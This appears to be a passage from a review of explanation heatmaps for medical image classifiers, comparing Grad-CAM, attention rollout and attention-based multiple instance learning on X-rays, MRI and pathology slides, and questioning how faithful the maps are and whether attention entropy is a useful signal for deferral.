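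The studies disagree partly because one measured plausibility and the other measured faithfulness. They also compared different methods, and Barekatain and Glocker included neither raw attention nor the Chefer method. The results are fairly consistent where the models are similar. In Chung and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM had its highest average hit rate, 0.59, when the model started from DINO, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three starting points. Grad-CAM did poorly in both studies with a standard vision transformer pretrained on labelled photographs. How well Grad-CAM works on a transformer seems to depend heavily on pretraining.

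### Focused maps are not always more faithful

The choice of method alone can make a map look diffuse. In *TransUNet-GradCAM*, Asare, Sagoe and colleagues (2025) used two methods to map the same foot-ulcer outlining model on each of 200 photographs. On average, 87% of the Grad-CAM heat lay inside the expert's outline, compared with 10% for attention rollout. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which clears much of the background, while rollout averages many heads and usually leaves some weight everywhere. Someone who took diffuse heat as a sign of uncertainty would therefore trust or distrust this model depending on which map they saw.

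Rollout nevertheless did better on the removal tests. Insertion minus deletion was −0.069 for rollout and −0.116 for Grad-CAM (p = 0.038), and Asare and colleagues conclude that rollout is more faithful. But both scores are negative, so possibly neither map beats a random order. The model also outlined ulcers equally well after the researchers removed the transformer layers and retrained it, so its performance depended little on the attention that rollout displays.

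*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* included a random baseline. The test keeps only the highlighted part of a chest X-ray and measures the prediction score as that part grows. The area under the curve was 0.594 for Grad-CAM, 0.683 for a random mask and 0.735 for guided integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused despite its low score. The paper treats this mismatch as a reason for caution about the test, but it is at least as good a reason for caution about the focused maps.

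Wrong predictions can have focused maps too. Barekatain and Glocker show two errors by the DINO model. It misclassified a monocyte as an immature granulocyte with 67% confidence, with the heat concentrated around the nucleus. It also classified a benign breast lesion as malignant with 79% confidence, with the heat in the centre of the lesion. The maps for the correct classes were weaker, and the one for monocyte was more diffuse. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but a rule that accepts predictions with focused maps would probably have accepted both errors.

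### Choices that change a removal test

Removal tests have their own problems, which *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* examined on breast MRI scans. The model was a transformer that sorts scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The researchers tested seven kinds of heatmap on 116 scans and replaced the removed patches in four ways. The table shows the deletion area for a random order and for the two best methods, where lower is better:

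| Replacement | Random order | Gradient attention rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The black and white patches had intensities far outside the range found in the scans. A few black patches can disrupt the model wherever they are, which would explain why even the best maps hardly beat a random order. Attention masking leaves the pixels unchanged and prevents the model from attending to the removed patches. Using it widened the gap between Grad-CAM and a random order from 0.008 to 0.176.

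The study recommends attention masking and concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. This is an overstatement for the two best methods, which stayed in the top two with all four replacements. The gaps between them were at most 0.010, well within the confidence intervals. The replacement mainly affected whether the test could distinguish a good map from a random one.

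The comparison also depended on how much was removed. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout tied over the full test, but rollout was slightly better over the first 30% of removals (0.110 against 0.117). This early part would matter more to someone who looks only at the brightest areas.

A third choice is whether to compare class-specific maps, such as Grad-CAM, with maps that are the same for every class, such as raw attention. When the researchers removed this difference by averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for raw attention in the last layer. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage may therefore come from information about the class. The comparison is rough because the averaged version also handles negative gradients differently, but the recommendation to report the two kinds of map separately is sensible.

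Researchers must also decide whether to track the probability of the predicted class or the true class. The two are the same when the model is correct. When it is wrong, hiding the evidence for its answer should lower the probability of that answer and may raise that of the true class. A hospital deciding whether to defer knows only the predicted class.

In the study's example of a malignant scan, Grad-CAM's map was more diffuse than those of the other class-specific methods, although Grad-CAM had the best insertion score and tied for the best deletion score. In Barekatain and Glocker's images, rollout's maps were the scattered ones. So diffuseness is not a fixed property of either method or a sign of low faithfulness. But the breast MRI results come from a single model that classified only 57% of the scans correctly, and the ranking may differ for better models.

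### Attention over thousands of patches

Attention has a more direct role in models for pathology slides. A digital slide can contain 10 billion pixels, far too many for an ordinary classifier, so researchers cut it into hundreds or thousands of patches. One network turns each patch into a vector. An attention layer takes a weighted average of the vectors, as in the text classifiers, and the model then classifies that average.

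This design is called attention-based multiple instance learning. It needs only a label for the whole slide, such as "tumour" or "no tumour", so pathologists don't have to mark every patch. Many papers display the weights as a map of the diseased regions.

For patches as for words, a high weight can mark evidence against the prediction. Suppose the last step is linear, as in the classifiers that Tutek and Šnajder analysed, so the slide's score is the weighted sum of the patches' own scores:

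| Patch | Weight | Score for tumour | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Slide | 1.0 | | 0.4 |

The slide's score of 0.4 corresponds to a 60% probability of tumour, but the patch with the most attention lowers the score. Without this patch, and with the other weights rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25, the score would rise to 2.5 and the probability to 92%. The third patch would look almost blank on a heatmap, although it contributes two-thirds as much to the score as the second.

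This breakdown is exact only when the last step is linear. Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* that most of these networks contain non-linear steps, so patches with low attention can still contribute substantially to the prediction. Additive models avoid this problem because their predictions can be split exactly among regions. Sun and colleagues' model bases its prediction only on the most attended patches and adds up scores for concepts that pathologists use. On a set of lymph-node slides, 87.1% of the 20 most attended patches lay within the tumour.

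### Hot regions on healthy slides

The weights must sum to 1 even on a slide with no tumour, so some patches will always have more than others. The usual display then exaggerates the differences by rescaling each weight $a_k$ within its slide:

$$a_k' = \frac{a_k - a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}$$

The patch with the highest weight always gets the value 1, which is shown in the hottest colour. A healthy slide with 10,000 patches might have nearly equal weights, from 0.00009 to 0.00011, while a few tumour patches on another slide have weights of 0.01. The top patches on both slides would look equally hot, although the healthy patch has 1.1 times the average weight and the tumour patches have 100 times the average.

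Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2022) found in *DTFD-MIL* that the attention maps of tumour-free lymph-node slides always had strong false positive regions. Some of the strongest were on neutral or even blank areas. They observed this on parts of only five slides, but the formula makes it likely on any healthy slide.

Zhang and colleagues propose a map based on the Grad-CAM calculation. When the last step is linear, this calculation gives exactly the contributions in the example above, and the method converts them into a probability for each patch. If the score for "no tumour" is zero everywhere, the three patches get 0.35, 0.65 and 0.60, so the map correctly shows the most attended patch as evidence against a tumour. Most of the false regions disappeared in these maps. Part of the improvement may be cosmetic, because they left out patches with probabilities around 0.5, and a patch with almost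 no weight gets a value close to 0.5.

Rescaling also matters for deferral, because giving each map its own colour scale hides the large difference in attention entropy between the two imagined slides.

### How often the maps mislead

To count misleading maps, researchers need to know which patches matter. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, built artificial "slides", each a collection of 250 random vectors, images of handwritten digits or measurements of single cells from breast tumours. In the simplest task, a collection was positive if it contained at least one item of a certain type. In the harder tasks, the label depended on whether two types were both present ("and") or exactly one was ("exclusive or").

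They used AUROC to score how well each trained model's attention distinguished important items from unimportant ones. For each combination of data and task, they picked the five model designs with the best validation accuracy and trained each 100 times. They called a design bad if at least 10% of its trained models scored below 0.65.

By that standard, 2 of 15 designs were bad on the simplest task and 10 of 15 were bad on each harder task. The share of misleading models ranged from 1.3% for digits on the simplest task to 69.3% for random vectors on the "and" task.

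Accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model's attention was misleading. On the simplest task with random vectors, every model classified all the validation collections correctly, yet the attention scores of models with the same design could differ by as much as 0.74. The misleading models that Haab and colleagues illustrate gave nearly equal attention to most items, so their diffuse attention was clearly not a sign of doubtful predictions.

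These results may overstate the problem for slides with small tumours. In the simplest task, about half the items in a positive collection were important, so a model could succeed by averaging everything. On Zhang and colleagues' lymph-node slides, plain averaging gave an AUROC of only 0.528, compared with 0.854 for standard attention. Training is more likely to put weight on a small tumour when the model needs attention to find it. Haab and colleagues say that their results hold for other proportions, but not when important items are extremely rare.

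Their remedy is to combine the attention of 20 trained models, which takes 20 times as much training. With 20 models of different designs, the misleading share fell to zero on seven of the nine combinations, but it was still 15.3% for random vectors on the "and" task.

In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) also found, on real slides, that a model can classify slides accurately while its attention locates tumours poorly. A transformer called TransMIL detected lymph-node slides with metastases almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, but its attention located the tumour patches with an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.282. Standard attention had a slightly lower AUROC for slides, 0.987, but its area under the precision-recall curve for locating the patches was 0.932.

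### Training a second attention map

Chraki and colleagues' own method, CAR-MIL, changes how the attention layer learns by adding a second attention layer that uses the same patch vectors and classifier. The first layer produces the diagnosis, and the second learns to weaken it with the smallest possible change in attention. In the three-patch example, changing the weights from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 lowers the slide's score from 0.4 to −0.3, which reverses the diagnosis. The second layer's map would therefore highlight patch 1, the evidence against a tumour.

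The training objective has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$$

The first part penalises wrong diagnoses by the main layer. The second rewards a large difference between the two layers' scores for the correct class, and the third penalises differences between their attention scores before softmax. The constants $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between the three parts.

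Chraki and colleagues tested the maps on collections of handwritten digits. In one task, the class depends on whether a collection contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. In the other, it depends on whether the collection contains two consecutive digits from 0 to 4. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for finding supporting digits, and the average for finding supporting and opposing ones:

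| Method | 8s and 9s, supporting | 8s and 9s, both kinds | Consecutive digits, supporting | Consecutive digits, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 0.868 | 0.531 | 0.769 | 0.615 |
| Standard model, one digit at a time | 0.879 | 0.877 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| CAR-MIL | 0.868 | 0.897 | 0.857 | 0.846 |

On the first task, CAR-MIL was no better than standard attention at finding supporting digits, so its whole gain came from finding opposing ones. Standard attention has no map for opposing evidence, so the researchers simply reversed its weights. The stronger baseline in the second row runs the standard model on each digit alone and uses the predictions as a map. It nearly matched CAR-MIL on the first task without any change in training. CAR-MIL's advantage is clearer on the second task, where a digit's role depends on the others in the collection.

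On real slides, CAR-MIL was usually at least as accurate as standard attention. It was also about as good at locating tumour patches, scoring 0.948 with one measure of the distance between attention scores and 0.917 with another, compared with 0.932 for standard attention.

The researchers also ran a deletion test on breast cancer slides. As they removed the highest-ranked patches, CAR-MIL's confidence fell steadily, while the standard model's did not. But they ranked CAR-MIL's patches by the difference between its two maps, so the test doesn't show that the main map alone is faithful. That difference might help identify slides where a small shift in attention would reverse the diagnosis, but they used only correctly diagnosed slides, and testing it as a warning signal would require misdiagnosed ones too.

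### Comparing an attended patch with normal tissue

Another response is to check whether an attended patch looks abnormal. In *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026) compare each highly attended patch with normal tissue. Their method selects every patch whose attention score before softmax is above a fixed threshold, which they can set from separate normal tissue. A healthy slide may therefore have no selected patches, whereas a rescaled heatmap always has a hottest patch.

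For each selected patch, the method finds the most similar patches in a collection of normal tissue and picks the most central of these as a reference. It then tests whether the selected patch differs from the reference by more than random noise would produce.

An ordinary p-value would be wrong here because the data determined which two patches were compared. The attention layer may favour unusual patches, which makes large differences more common, while the search for a similar reference makes them less common. Selective inference corrects for this by calculating how often a difference at least this large would arise by chance among outcomes that would have led to the same selection. Hashimoto and colleagues report that the method kept false positives at the intended rate on artificial data and handwritten digits, and that it can be applied to real slides.

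The guarantee assumes that each image patch consists of a fixed signal plus normally distributed noise of known size. The null hypothesis is that the two patches have exactly the same signal. Healthy tissue from two different patients would rarely have identical signals, so a significant result could come from a fold, a stain or ordinary variation as well as from a tumour. The result also concerns only the patch's appearance and doesn't show whether the patch counted for or against the diagnosis.

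Attention entropy is a poor way to decide when the model in this study should defer. During training, the model squeezes each attention score into a narrow range before softmax, as the early Alzheimer's network did. If that range is 0 to 1 and there are 10,000 patches, the normalised entropy of the weights can't fall below about 0.987, however certain the diagnosis is.
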